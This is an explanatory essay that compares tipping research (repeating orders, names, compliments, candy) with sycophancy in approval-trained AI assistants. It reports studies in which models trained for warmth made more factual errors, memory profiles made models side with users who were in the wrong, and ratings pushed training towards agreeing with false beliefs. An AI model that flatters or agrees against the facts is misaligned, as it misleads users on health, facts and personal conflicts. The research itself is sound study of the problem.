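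Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers checked for other changes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. A developer who ran only those tests would have noticed little wrong with most of the models.

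Length explains little of the effect. The warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. After the researchers adjusted for length, the warm models' error rate was still 7 points higher.

The most useful check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower, so training on rewritten conversations was not enough by itself to cause the damage.

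The results from the cold models do not rule out the possibility that some warm rewrites changed the content of the original answers. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve the facts, and they compared a random 50 of its rewrites with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to 6 per cent of the full set, or about 220 answers, could have changed the content without the check catching any. GPT-4o might occasionally have softened a correction to make an answer sound warmer, and the five models would then have learned to soften corrections from those examples. The cold rewrites would not reveal this, because GPT-4o had no reason to soften anything in them.

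The researchers also instructed three of the original models to be warm, without training them on rewritten answers. The models again made more mistakes, by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief, although the effect was smaller and less consistent than after training. Softened examples cannot explain those mistakes, so the link between warmth and error seems real, but the rewriting may have made it look stronger than it is.

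The researchers suggest that the link comes from the models' training text. People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, so in human writing a warm tone and a reluctance to contradict tend to appear together, and a model that learns more of one may pick up the other. If that is right, approval training could cause the same damage just because users reward warmth, even if they never reward a wrong answer.

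The size of the damage in a current assistant is uncertain. The models in the experiment date from 2024, and today's assistants make far fewer factual mistakes. Commercial developers also combine several kinds of training, some of which reward accuracy directly. The researchers do not claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect.

### When warmth is the help

Some users want warmth more than information. For someone who writes to an assistant on the night after a funeral, a kind reply may be the service itself, as a joke may be for a diner on an evening out. In PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, Ibrahim similarly says the takeaway is not that "warmth is bad". The main tasks in the experiment all had a correct answer, so the results are not evidence against warmth when the user needs comfort.

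That is a good reason not to treat every warm reply as a tip-seeking style. But a grieving user and a user with a mistaken idea about a medicine may both give a kind reply a thumbs-up, though it served only the first user well. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to measure outcomes as well as approval, such as whether the grieving user still feels better a week later or whether the other user takes the right dose. Comfort can be the wrong response even in personal matters. Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that warm models also wrongly side with users who ask for personal advice.

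Sad users perhaps most deserve a warm reply, but they are also the users with whom the warm models lost the most accuracy. A frightened person who asks whether coughing will stop a heart attack needs kindness, but needs even more to hear that it won't. Most models give that answer, but in a web summary under the same title (2026), the researchers write that a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

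A reply can be both kind and correct, as good doctors show. The researchers propose training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Nobody yet knows how well either would work. Both require the developer to check accuracy separately from user ratings, because a user who believes that coughing stops a heart attack will not mark down an answer that agrees.

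## Repeating the order and remembering the customer

Smiling doesn't change the food a customer gets, but repeating the order may. If the waitress misheard "no onions", the customer can correct her before anyone starts the burger. People may also enjoy hearing their own words back, so a larger tip could come from a more accurate order, from liking the waitress more, or from both. Similarly, remembering that a regular is allergic to shellfish is part of doing the job well, while remembering the regular's name mostly makes a good impression.

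### Word for word in the Netherlands

For *Mimicry for money* (2003), the psychologist Rick van Baaren and three colleagues had a waitress in the southern Netherlands repeat the orders of half her customers word for word. She answered the other half with a positive phrase such as "Coming right up!" Repeating the orders almost doubled the average tip, to nearly three guilders (about $1.20), according to Loose Wire Blog's *Copy the customer, get a bigger tip* (2003), which summarizes a news report in Nature.

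In a second experiment, the researchers also recorded the average tip before the study began. They needed this baseline because a brisk "okay!" might annoy customers and lower their tips, which could produce the same gap between the groups even if repeating the order had no effect. Kulesza, Muniak and colleagues (2023), in *Mimicry or Responsiveness?*, raise this problem for mimicry research in general, since most of it compares copying with a partner who withholds normal reactions. Van Baaren's customers tipped more after hearing their orders repeated than customers had tipped at baseline, so repetition did seem to increase tips.

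An excerpt from Lynn's booklet, reprinted by ILWU Local 142, gives fuller figures for a test with two waitresses, probably the second experiment. When they answered "okay!" or "coming up!", 52 per cent of customers left a tip, and those who did left 1.36 guilders on average. When they repeated the order, 78 per cent tipped, and the average was 2.73 guilders.

Dutch restaurants add a service charge to the bill, so a tip there is a fairly good sign that the customer was pleased, as van Baaren argues in a later article for the hospitality trade. A Dutch tip is also more like a click of approval than an American tip is, because about half the customers left nothing after an ordinary reply.

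### Whether fewer mistakes explain the tips

Some diners do value having their order checked. A columnist for CNN/Money (2004) likes waiters to repeat orders because it is "always nice to know" that they heard correctly. But preventing mistakes can't account for a jump from 52 to 78 per cent. Suppose customers who got the right food tipped 78 per cent of the time in both groups, and customers who got the wrong food never tipped. The waitresses would then have had to make mistakes in a third of the orders they didn't repeat.

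Van Baaren's later article has better evidence. The servers showed customers that they had taken the order, in one case by writing it down at the table. They still earned more when they repeated the order word for word than when they paraphrased it or wrote it down. A paraphrase gives the customer much the same chance to catch a mistake, so the extra money must have come from the copied words or something else that changed with them.

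Copying customers also encourages tipping when it can no longer prevent a mistake in the order. Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues (2023), in *The chameleon effect in customer relationship management*, describe an earlier restaurant experiment in which copying a customer even once made a tip more likely, whether the waitress did it at the beginning of the visit or at the end.

Repeating orders may still prevent mistakes. If it prevented a wrong dish at one table in thirty, it would be well worth the few seconds it takes, but average tips would barely change. To measure that benefit, a researcher would have to count wrong dishes with and without repetition.

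### How reliably copying pleases people

Lelonkiewicz, Pickering and Branigan (2021), in *Does it pay to imitate?*, doubt that the Dutch experiments isolated the effect of copying. Van Baaren and colleagues asked the waitresses to behave the same way with everyone but reported no check that they did. The waitresses may have said less to the customers whose orders they didn't repeat, which could have seemed rude.

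Experiments at other counters give some support for repeating customers' words. At a grocery chain's complaints desk, Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues had a clerk either repeat each complaint ("The point is that the TV you bought from our store stopped working...") or answer with words such as "yes" and "clear". The 46 customers rated the clerk 6.4 out of 7 after repetition and 5.6 without it, and they rated the store higher too. The short answers may have seemed cold here as well. *The Echo Effect* (2014), an experiment at a currency exchange by some of the same researchers, used a stronger comparison and found that repeating customers' words made them more helpful than ordinary dialogue did.

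Lelonkiewicz and colleagues found in two experiments that copying people's words did not affect how they rated a partner. Participants took turns naming pictures by typing, with a partner who was really a computer program. For example, if a participant had called something an eraser, the program later called it either an eraser or a rubber. The 155 people in the first experiment rated a partner who copied them 5.60 out of 9 and one who used different words 5.57. Letting the partners introduce themselves in the second experiment made no difference.

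Participants in these two experiments named pictures rather than ordering dinner, but the setup is the closest to a chat window because they typed to a program. The results suggest that an assistant gains little by reusing single words from a user's message. Repeating a whole request may work better because it shows that someone listened, but the gain may still be modest. *The spillover effect of mimicry* (2024) reports that copying people made them more likely to give to charity but did not increase how much they gave, and that the effect was weaker than earlier researchers had assumed.

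### Thanking customers by name

For her master's thesis, *Tipping Tips* (1999), Karen Rodrigue asked 20 servers in six restaurants to toss a coin for every customer who paid by credit card. When returning the slip to sign, the server said either "Thank you Mr./Ms. X. I hope you enjoyed your meal" or the same words without the name, depending on the toss. Over four weeks and 7,787 orders, the average tip was 13.96 per cent without the name and 15.42 per cent with it.

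The servers used the name after the meal, so it could not have improved the service. The result also does not depend on one server's charm, because ten men and ten women took part.

The servers do not seem to have followed the coin toss, though. They used the name with 1,431 of 3,176 customers at lunch and 2,489 of 4,611 at dinner. At either meal, a fair coin would produce a split that uneven less than one time in a million. If servers skipped the name with customers they found unfriendly, those customers would have lowered the average tip for thanks without the name, and the true effect of using the name would be smaller than 1.5 points.

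In *The Effect Of Mutual Introductions And Addressing Customers By Name On Tipping* (Seiter, Givens and Weger, 2016), two waitresses served 194 customers. They also earned more in tips, by 6 per cent, when they exchanged names with customers at the start and kept using them.

Lynn advises servers to use customers' names and repeat their orders. In the Los Angeles Times article *Grin big, predict sun and tuck a flower behind each ear*, he answers the charge that such tactics are manipulative with "Of course", but adds that insincere servers are less common than those who like their customers and want to please them.

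However, good intentions do not guarantee good service. A server who takes a large order without writing it down may impress the customers but forget a side salad.

### What assistants should pick up

These results predict that approval-trained assistants will restate requests, copy the user's wording and tone, and bring up stored facts about the user. Only some of this should improve the answers. Restating a request can expose a misunderstanding, and a stored fact can make advice fit better, but users may reward both habits even when they don't help.

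Style matching is hard to use as evidence of what user approval teaches a model, because developers sometimes ask for it directly. In 2025, ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI places before a conversation, included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". If ChatGPT answered slang with slang, it may have been following that instruction rather than a habit learned from users' approval.

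Sometimes an assistant should copy its user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, mention assistants that draft a person's emails, which ought to sound like that person. Copying becomes a problem when the assistant copies the person's opinions as well as their tone. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users and found complaints that the answers changed with the framing of the question. They searched for posts about flattery and agreement, so we can't tell from these complaints how common the problem is.

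### What stored facts do to advice

A stored profile lets an assistant adapt to users before they type anything, much as some servers sort guests by how much they expect them to tip. Jain and colleagues tested whether such profiles make assistants more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 American students put their usual questions to a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, making about 90 queries each.

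The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, each ending with some version of "Was I wrong?" The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum, where readers had decided that each writer was in the wrong. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them so that any student could plausibly have written them.

The researchers tested each model with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile they had distilled from those conversations. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the replies, counting one as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong. On a sample of 300 replies, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5 per cent of the time.

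| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini (OpenAI) | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

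When given a profile of the user, Gemini said the user was not at fault in about three quarters of its replies, up from under a third without one. Whether someone behaved badly towards a friend should not depend on what they study or cook, so the extra agreement doesn't seem like better advice.

The agreement doesn't seem to depend on how accurately the model can describe the student, either. The students rated how well Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini described their personalities, and accuracy made no significant difference to how often the models sided with them. Adding conversations unrelated to the student also increased agreement, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Much of the effect of a long history may therefore come from its length. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because it produced gibberish with 38 per cent of the students' histories, which the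 researchers had to leave out.

The profiles had the largest effects, but they came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the facts about the user. Giving the models a stranger's profile with the same instruction would help separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the facts.

Facts about the user did matter when models explained policies. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained possible government policies on topics such as taxes and immigration, with and without access to a student's conversations. The students then rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Access to the conversations made no significant difference on average. But students rated the explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views when the model had a very accurate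 picture of those views than when it had none.

The researchers tested finished models and did not train any, so they can't say whether users' approval caused these habits. The profiles may also have been simpler than those in a commercial memory feature. The habits are not inevitable, since GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, became no more agreeable with either kind of context.

Jain and colleagues measured only the harms of memory. But a profile that records a nut allergy should make recipes safer, and one that records which programming language someone uses saves the assistant from having to ask. A fair trial would give a model the same profile for requests where memory could help and requests where it could lead to undeserved reassurance, and count both effects.

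### Telling a confirmed order from an echo

A user can judge a restatement by whether it could change what the assistant delivers. When a server repeats an order, the customer can correct it before the kitchen starts. If an assistant writes "You want to move the meeting to Tuesday and tell everyone except Sam" and then waits, the user can also correct it, which is very useful before a task that will take hours. If an assistant opens with "You're asking how to get red wine out of a wool carpet" and carries straight on, the restatement would make a misreading easier to spot, but the user couldn't correct it before getting the wrong answer.

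To check how remembered facts affect an answer, a user can ask the same question several times with the memory feature on and several times with it off. Some of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study did something similar by pretending to be someone else. If a recipe leaves out peanuts only when memory is on, because the profile lists an allergy, the change helps the user. But if the answer is "you owe your flatmate an apology" with memory off and "you did nothing wrong" with it on, and the profile contains nothing about the quarrel, the user probably still owes the apology.

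## Compliments and agreement with the customer

Besides repeating a customer's order, servers can praise the customer's choice or agree with the customer's opinions about the weather or the local team. Psychologists call this kind of praise and agreement ingratiation. John Seiter, a communication researcher at Utah State University, has spent years testing both tactics on paying customers.

### Compliments in restaurants and salons

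Seiter published a first restaurant experiment on compliments in 2007. In *The Effect of Compliments on Tipping Behavior in Hair Styling Salons* (2007), Seiter and Dutson tested compliments in salons. Two women cut and styled the hair of 115 customers and complimented some of them as they worked. The complimented customers tipped significantly more than the others.

In *The Effect of Generalized Compliments, Sex of Server, and Size of Dining Party* (Seiter and Weger, 2010), two waiters and two waitresses served 360 parties at dinner and told about half of them that they had made an excellent choice. Tips were about 3 per cent higher with the compliment, according to *Why we tip and how to get a bigger tip* (Jarrett, 2010).

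It isn't clear whether the reported increase is 3 per cent of the tip or three percentage points of the bill, but three points seems more likely. A 3 per cent rise in an 18 per cent tip is only about half a percentage point of the bill. If tips vary by about six points, 360 parties would be far too few to distinguish that increase from chance, yet the result was statistically significant. However, the researchers' estimate of an extra $1 to $5 per shift suggests the smaller increase.

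The average combined opposite effects. Parties of two or three tipped more after a compliment, parties of four tipped about the same, and larger parties tipped less. One of the waitresses also received smaller tips when she complimented customers, and the researchers suspected that she seemed insincere.

Sincerity might also explain the differences between party sizes. A couple hears one or two compliments, while a table of six may hear the server call every order excellent. That is a guess, and because the study had only four servers, the pattern could partly reflect who served the big tables.

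### Agreement compared with praise

The most direct comparison is Seiter and Weger's (2023) *Waiter, there’s a fly in my soup!*, in which servers used humour, paid compliments, agreed simply with customers' opinions, agreed in an exaggerated way, or did none of these. Humour and simple agreement raised tip percentages significantly, but compliments and exaggerated agreement did not.

The result for compliments may not contradict the earlier experiments, because a gain can be real and still too small for an experiment to detect. Telling a three-point gain from luck takes about 32 tables with compliments and 32 without, and a one-point gain takes nearly 300 of each. If the 2023 experiment included many tables of four or more, or a server or two who sounded insincere, the average gain from compliments could easily have been too small to detect. Compliments seem to work for some servers at some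 tables, which makes them an unreliable way to earn a tip.

The advantage of agreement over compliments is also less certain than it sounds. Seiter and Weger's abstract reports that humour earned more than either compliments or exaggerated agreement, but does not report that simple agreement did. More tellingly, there was no significant gain when servers exaggerated their agreement. Customers seem to like a server who shares their opinion, unless the agreement looks like a technique for getting tips.

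### What assistants should pick up

Tipping research predicts that assistants trained on user approval will show moderate agreement more often than open flattery. Their tendency to agree should also vary with the rater and the topic, as the effect of a compliment on tips varied with the server and the group at the table.

Sun and Wang (2025) found a similar pattern in a chatbot experiment, *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They randomly assigned 224 people to one of four versions of a chatbot, which was either complimentary or neutral in tone and either shifted towards the user's opinion or kept its own. Shifting made people see the complimentary chatbot as less authentic and trust it less, but it had the opposite effect for the neutral one. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun explains that people can often recognize excessive flattery, but that quiet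 changes of opinion are much harder to detect.

The experiment suggests why compliments and agreement might fare differently in training. A user can recognize "What a brilliant question!" as flattery without knowing the subject, but has to know the subject to see that "Yes, that's right" is wrong. However, the experiment measured trust, which is not the same as a thumbs-up, and it did not train a model on anyone's reactions.

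Agreement also matters more from an assistant than from a waiter. A waiter who pretends to like a customer's football team does no harm. But if a tenant asks an assistant, "My landlord can't keep my deposit, can he?", agreeing answers the question, and that answer may be correct. Counting how often an assistant agrees therefore can't show how sycophantic it is.

### A grader that allows for correct agreement

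In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) describe a grader they built at Meta that counts agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim needed correction, qualification or resistance.

The grader is a language model. It first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of religion or values, or impossible to verify. It then sorts the assistant's response into one of seven types, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. For example, the grader flags a response as inappropriate agreement if the assistant agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but not if it agrees that Canberra is.

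Each response also gets an agreement score, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation, regardless of whether agreeing was right. The grader's verdicts matched the majority view of three of the paper's authors on 275 of 299 examples. On another 99 examples, they matched the judgment of five experts 93 per cent of the time.

### Which answers people prefer

The researchers applied the grader to three collections of human choices between answers. Chatbot Arena contains votes by ordinary users who compared two models' answers. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked paid crowdworkers to imagine they had written the request and pick the more helpful answer. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, and its designers wanted to capture diverse values.

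For each collection, the researchers took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. In Chatbot Arena, these shares were 28.4 and 19.8 per cent, a gap of +8.6 points. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
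| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the users themselves | Too few | Too few | −7.7 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is justified, because an assistant should usually agree when a user states a true fact.

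Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits Community Alignment but not moral questions in Chatbot Arena, where the gap was widest, at +23.4 points, for claims that needed correcting.

The contrast between +23.4 and −2.3 supports the prediction that the pull depends on the rater. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, since that person may share a mistake in the question. This could explain the contrast. Chatbot Arena's voters are in that position, and so is a diner deciding on a tip. For example, someone who has just described a quarrel and been told they behaved badly is not a neutral judge of the reply.

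Other differences could explain the contrast. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so voters may have preferred a better model that also agreed more. The collections also contain different questions. The researchers say only that each narrow category has more than 100 comparisons. With little more than 100, a gap could be off by more than ten points, so the −2.3 might really be zero or slightly positive, though the +23.4 would still be clearly above zero.

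The effect of the stakes also differed between the datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the gap grew from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. A developer who knew only that people prefer agreement could not have predicted either change.

These figures test the prediction about raters and subjects better than the one about flattery, because the agreement score does not distinguish a plain "yes" from a gushing one. The −7.7 is the closest we have to a test of flattery, and it suggests that Community Alignment's annotators disliked answers that endorsed people's unsupported claims about themselves, though this too could be chance if the category is small.

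### How a small bias grows in training

Researchers have suspected for some time that human ratings encourage AI assistants to agree with users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. This finding did not explain how a slight preference for agreement could produce a strong habit of agreeing. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives an explanation from the standard training method.

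With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of that training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its score:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × score) / Z

The number β says how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Now take a question that contains a false belief. As a simple case, suppose that all the answers that agree with it have one score and all the answers that correct it have another. If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one with probability w, the Bradley-Terry model sets the difference between the scores at the logarithm of w / (1 − w). Putting that difference into the formula gives

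odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (w / (1 − w))^β

Suppose raters prefer agreement just 55 per cent of the time, and the untrained model agrees with the false belief in 30 per cent of its answers. The odds that raters prefer agreement are .55 / .45, or about 1.22, and training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by that number raised to the power β.

| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that agree |
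|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |

The raters in this example had the same slight preference for agreement throughout, and the training compounded its effect.

Real answers differ in more than whether they agree, so the paper also proves a general version. If p is the share of agreeing answers before training, the change in that share is

p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where M₁ is the average of e^(β × score) among the agreeing answers and M₀ the average among the correcting ones. Agreement grows whenever M₁ is larger. The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with, so a model that is sure of its facts is fairly safe. With a starting share of 1 per cent instead of 30, training at β = 5 would raise agreement only to about 3 per cent.

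Training can reduce agreement even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Under gentle training, whether agreement grows depends on the average of the logarithm of w / (1 − w) over pairs of answers, where w is the probability that the agreeing answer beats the correction. A few agreeing answers that almost always lose can therefore outweigh many that win narrowly. Suppose nine agreeing answers in ten beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of all comparisons, but the average logarithm is slightly negative, so very gentle training reduces agreement. Stronger training increases it, because it nearly eliminates the absurd answers and makes the plausible ones more common.

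To measure how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set and had the user suggest a wrong answer or challenge a correct one. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the correct answer, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several new answers, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

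So these reward models favoured correction on most, but not all, of the questions. To stop agreement from growing, the paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the simple case above, a penalty of about 0.2 cancels the raters' bias and keeps agreement at 30 per cent. The researchers have not tried this in a full training run, and it requires a detector that recognizes both the agreement and the false belief.

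### Agreement from written instructions

Training can also teach an assistant to agree with users when no user rates its answers. Developers sometimes give a language model a written rubric for grading answers, much as a restaurant chain gives its mystery shoppers a checklist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wondered whether rubrics for admirable qualities might accidentally reward agreement.

They picked 20 qualities likely to have this problem, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Anthropic's model Claude Opus write the rubrics. The request did not mention sycophancy, but in the rubric for social harmony, Opus instructed the grader to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

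The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps. For each quality, one copy learned from a rubric that emphasized it and another from a rubric that emphasized its opposite. The copies trained for the qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test answers and those trained for the opposites in 36.9 per cent, a difference of 2.95 points. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 qualities and was largest for supportiveness, at about 6 points.

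The effect grew steadily, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500, and showed no sign of levelling off. But the researchers chose the qualities because they expected them to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen qualities had effects in both directions. A copy trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately in 37.9 per cent of answers, so emphasizing the riskiest qualities added only about 2 points to an already high rate.

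### Agreement with a known customer

Facts about the user had a larger effect. The researchers put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before a message from that user, written to draw agreement. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points. It rose for every model, but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

This helps show whether the facts in a profile matter or any profile will do, which Jain and colleagues' experiment on memory profiles left open. Somebody else's profile made little difference here, so the match between the profile and the message does seem to matter. Long conversations had a smaller effect, which varied with their content. Chat that revealed a personality raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the chat was someone else's, while a long exchange about mathematics,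 science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points.

The effect was weaker when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, with a total increase of only 2.4 points. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by keeping the profile out of requests that need factual correction. The users were synthetic and the messages were designed to pressure the models, so the figures measure responses to that pressure rather than how often ordinary users get bad advice.

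The models also agreed inappropriately more often when a message signalled little openness to disagreement. Without any profile, they did so for 34 per cent of these messages, compared with 14 per cent of messages that signalled a lot of openness.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Questions about personal conflicts are a hard test of an assistant's tendency to agree, because the user is both the customer and a party to the conflict. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' answers to about 3,000 requests for advice with human answers from highly rated Reddit comments and professional columnists.

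According to the article's abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats as "49 percent more likely". The gap is really in percentage points, as the counts in an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), show. People endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of cases, and the models in 77 to 94 per cent, with an average of 87. The models therefore endorsed users a little more than twice as often as people did, whereas "49% more often" would mean they did so in only about 58 per cent of cases.

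These rates leave out answers that took no clear position, which were the majority for people and for every model. Across all answers, people explicitly endorsed the user in about 12 per cent and the models in about 25 per cent on average. These rates are much lower, but the models still endorsed the user about twice as often as people did.

The models also said the user was not at fault in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The human rate for these posts is zero only because the researchers selected them that way. Reddit's readers may be harsher than a user's friends, although the result persisted when the researchers used other people's judgments as the baseline.

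Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either sided with them or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Effect of a reply that sided with the participant | Imagined quarrels | Real conflicts |
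|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the reply | 9% to 15% higher | 9% higher |

These percentages compare average ratings on a seven-point scale. In the live chats, for example, when the adviser sided with people, their belief that they were right rose by about one point and their willingness to make amends fell by half a point. Participants also trusted the adviser more when it agreed with them. In the live chats and the first imagined experiment, they rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again.

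The participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel. They apologized or admitted fault in 75 per cent of the messages they wrote after a reply that disagreed with them, and in 50 per cent of those they wrote after a reply that took their side. Writing an apology for an experiment is closer to actual behaviour than giving a rating, though it is not the same as sending the apology.

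One of the experiments also varied the tone separately from the verdict, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' training had made models both warmer and more agreeable. The verdict affected how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends and how highly they rated the reply, but a friendly tone made no significant difference to any of these. This fits the prediction that users reward agreement more than a pleasing manner.

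The size of that reward is uncertain because the chatbot that disagreed in the live chats was unusually harsh. It had instructions to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some people may have rated the agreeable chatbot higher mainly because the other one condemned them. The researchers didn't include a neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. A chatbot that said "I can see why you were angry, but I think you owe her an apology" might have lost much less approval than the one they tested.

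### When users notice

If users could tell when an assistant was agreeing only to please them, they could withhold their approval, as diners at larger tables seemed to do with the servers who complimented them. Noshin and colleagues collected about 3,600 Reddit posts and 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 to see how people recognize sycophancy.

Stock praise was the easiest sign of flattery to notice. Users complained about replies that opened with "Beautiful" or "Perfect", or that complimented them on an ordinary technical question before answering it. One user wrote that they screamed inside at every such reply. Flattery also made the April 2025 update of ChatGPT so conspicuous.

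Users had to work harder to notice undeserved agreement. Some relied on what they already knew. One user, who was using ChatGPT for a startup, deliberately proposed bad ideas, and it supported all of them. Others asked a second model or looked in a book. These methods work, but a user who is happy with an answer has little reason to try them.

The people in the quarrel experiments mostly had no such doubts. Cheng and colleagues found that 7 per cent of participants' comments on the agreeable chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent of comments on the disagreeing one. In other experiments, which Hedrih (2026) describes for PsyPost in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Users who react like that would penalize an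 assistant for bias when it corrects them.

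## Candy, free drinks and larger bills

Servers can raise their tips with smiles and compliments, which are free, and also with things that somebody has to pay for. The server or the restaurant pays for the chocolate that comes with the bill, the diner pays for the dessert the server recommends, and the owner pays for the drink the bartender doesn't ring up.

### Chocolate with the bill

Strohmetz, Rind and colleagues (2002), in *Sweetening the Till*, tested whether candy raised tips at two restaurants. At the first, in Ithaca, New York, servers gave everyone at half the tables a chocolate just before the bill (Generally Thinking, *6 simple ways to get more tips as a server*). Tips averaged 18 per cent with the chocolate and 15 per cent without it.

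The second experiment, in New Jersey, varied the gift. According to Now I Know's *How to Mint Extra Tips?*, a waitress with five years' experience served 80 parties and brought some of them a basket of miniature Hershey's chocolates. Before each bill, she received a random instruction to do one of four things. *Give Them Candy*, a page on a website about persuasion, lists the average tips.

| What the waitress offered each diner | Average tip |
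|---|---|
| No candy | 18.95% |
| One piece | 19.59% |
| Two pieces at once | 21.62% |
| One piece, then a second as she was leaving | 22.99% |

Diners in the last two groups could take the same amount of chocolate, but they tipped 1.4 points more when the waitress started to leave, turned back and offered another piece, as if she had decided to do them in particular a favour. If chocolate worked by cheering people up, that wouldn't explain the difference. A friendlier impression of the waitress doesn't explain everything either, because diners offered two pieces at once tipped more than those offered one. Strohmetz and colleagues conclude that the best explanation is reciprocity, the feeling that a gift ought to be repaid.

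That argument rules out each rival explanation separately, but not the two together. More chocolate could improve the diners' mood, and turning back could make the waitress more likeable. The gap of 1.4 points is also small for groups of about 20 parties. If tips varied by six points, luck alone would produce a gap that large nearly half the time. The researchers adjusted for party size and method of payment, which should have removed some of that variation, but one waitress at one restaurant is still weak evidence for a claim about why people tip. In a better test, the server would say that the second piece came from the restaurant, so diners would get the same chocolate but owe the server less.

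Rodrigue ran a larger candy experiment in the same thesis as her test of customers' names. Nine male and nine female servers gave no candy in the first and third weeks, and left two Andes mints per customer in the second and fourth. Over about 9,300 orders, weekly tips averaged 14.2, 16.2, 14.1 and 16.0 per cent. A general drift in tips is very unlikely to explain this rise and fall, but the servers knew which week it was and may have been more cheerful when they had mints to give. Rodrigue suggests friendliness, mood and an impression of extra service as possible reasons for the larger tips, but her experiment can't separate them.

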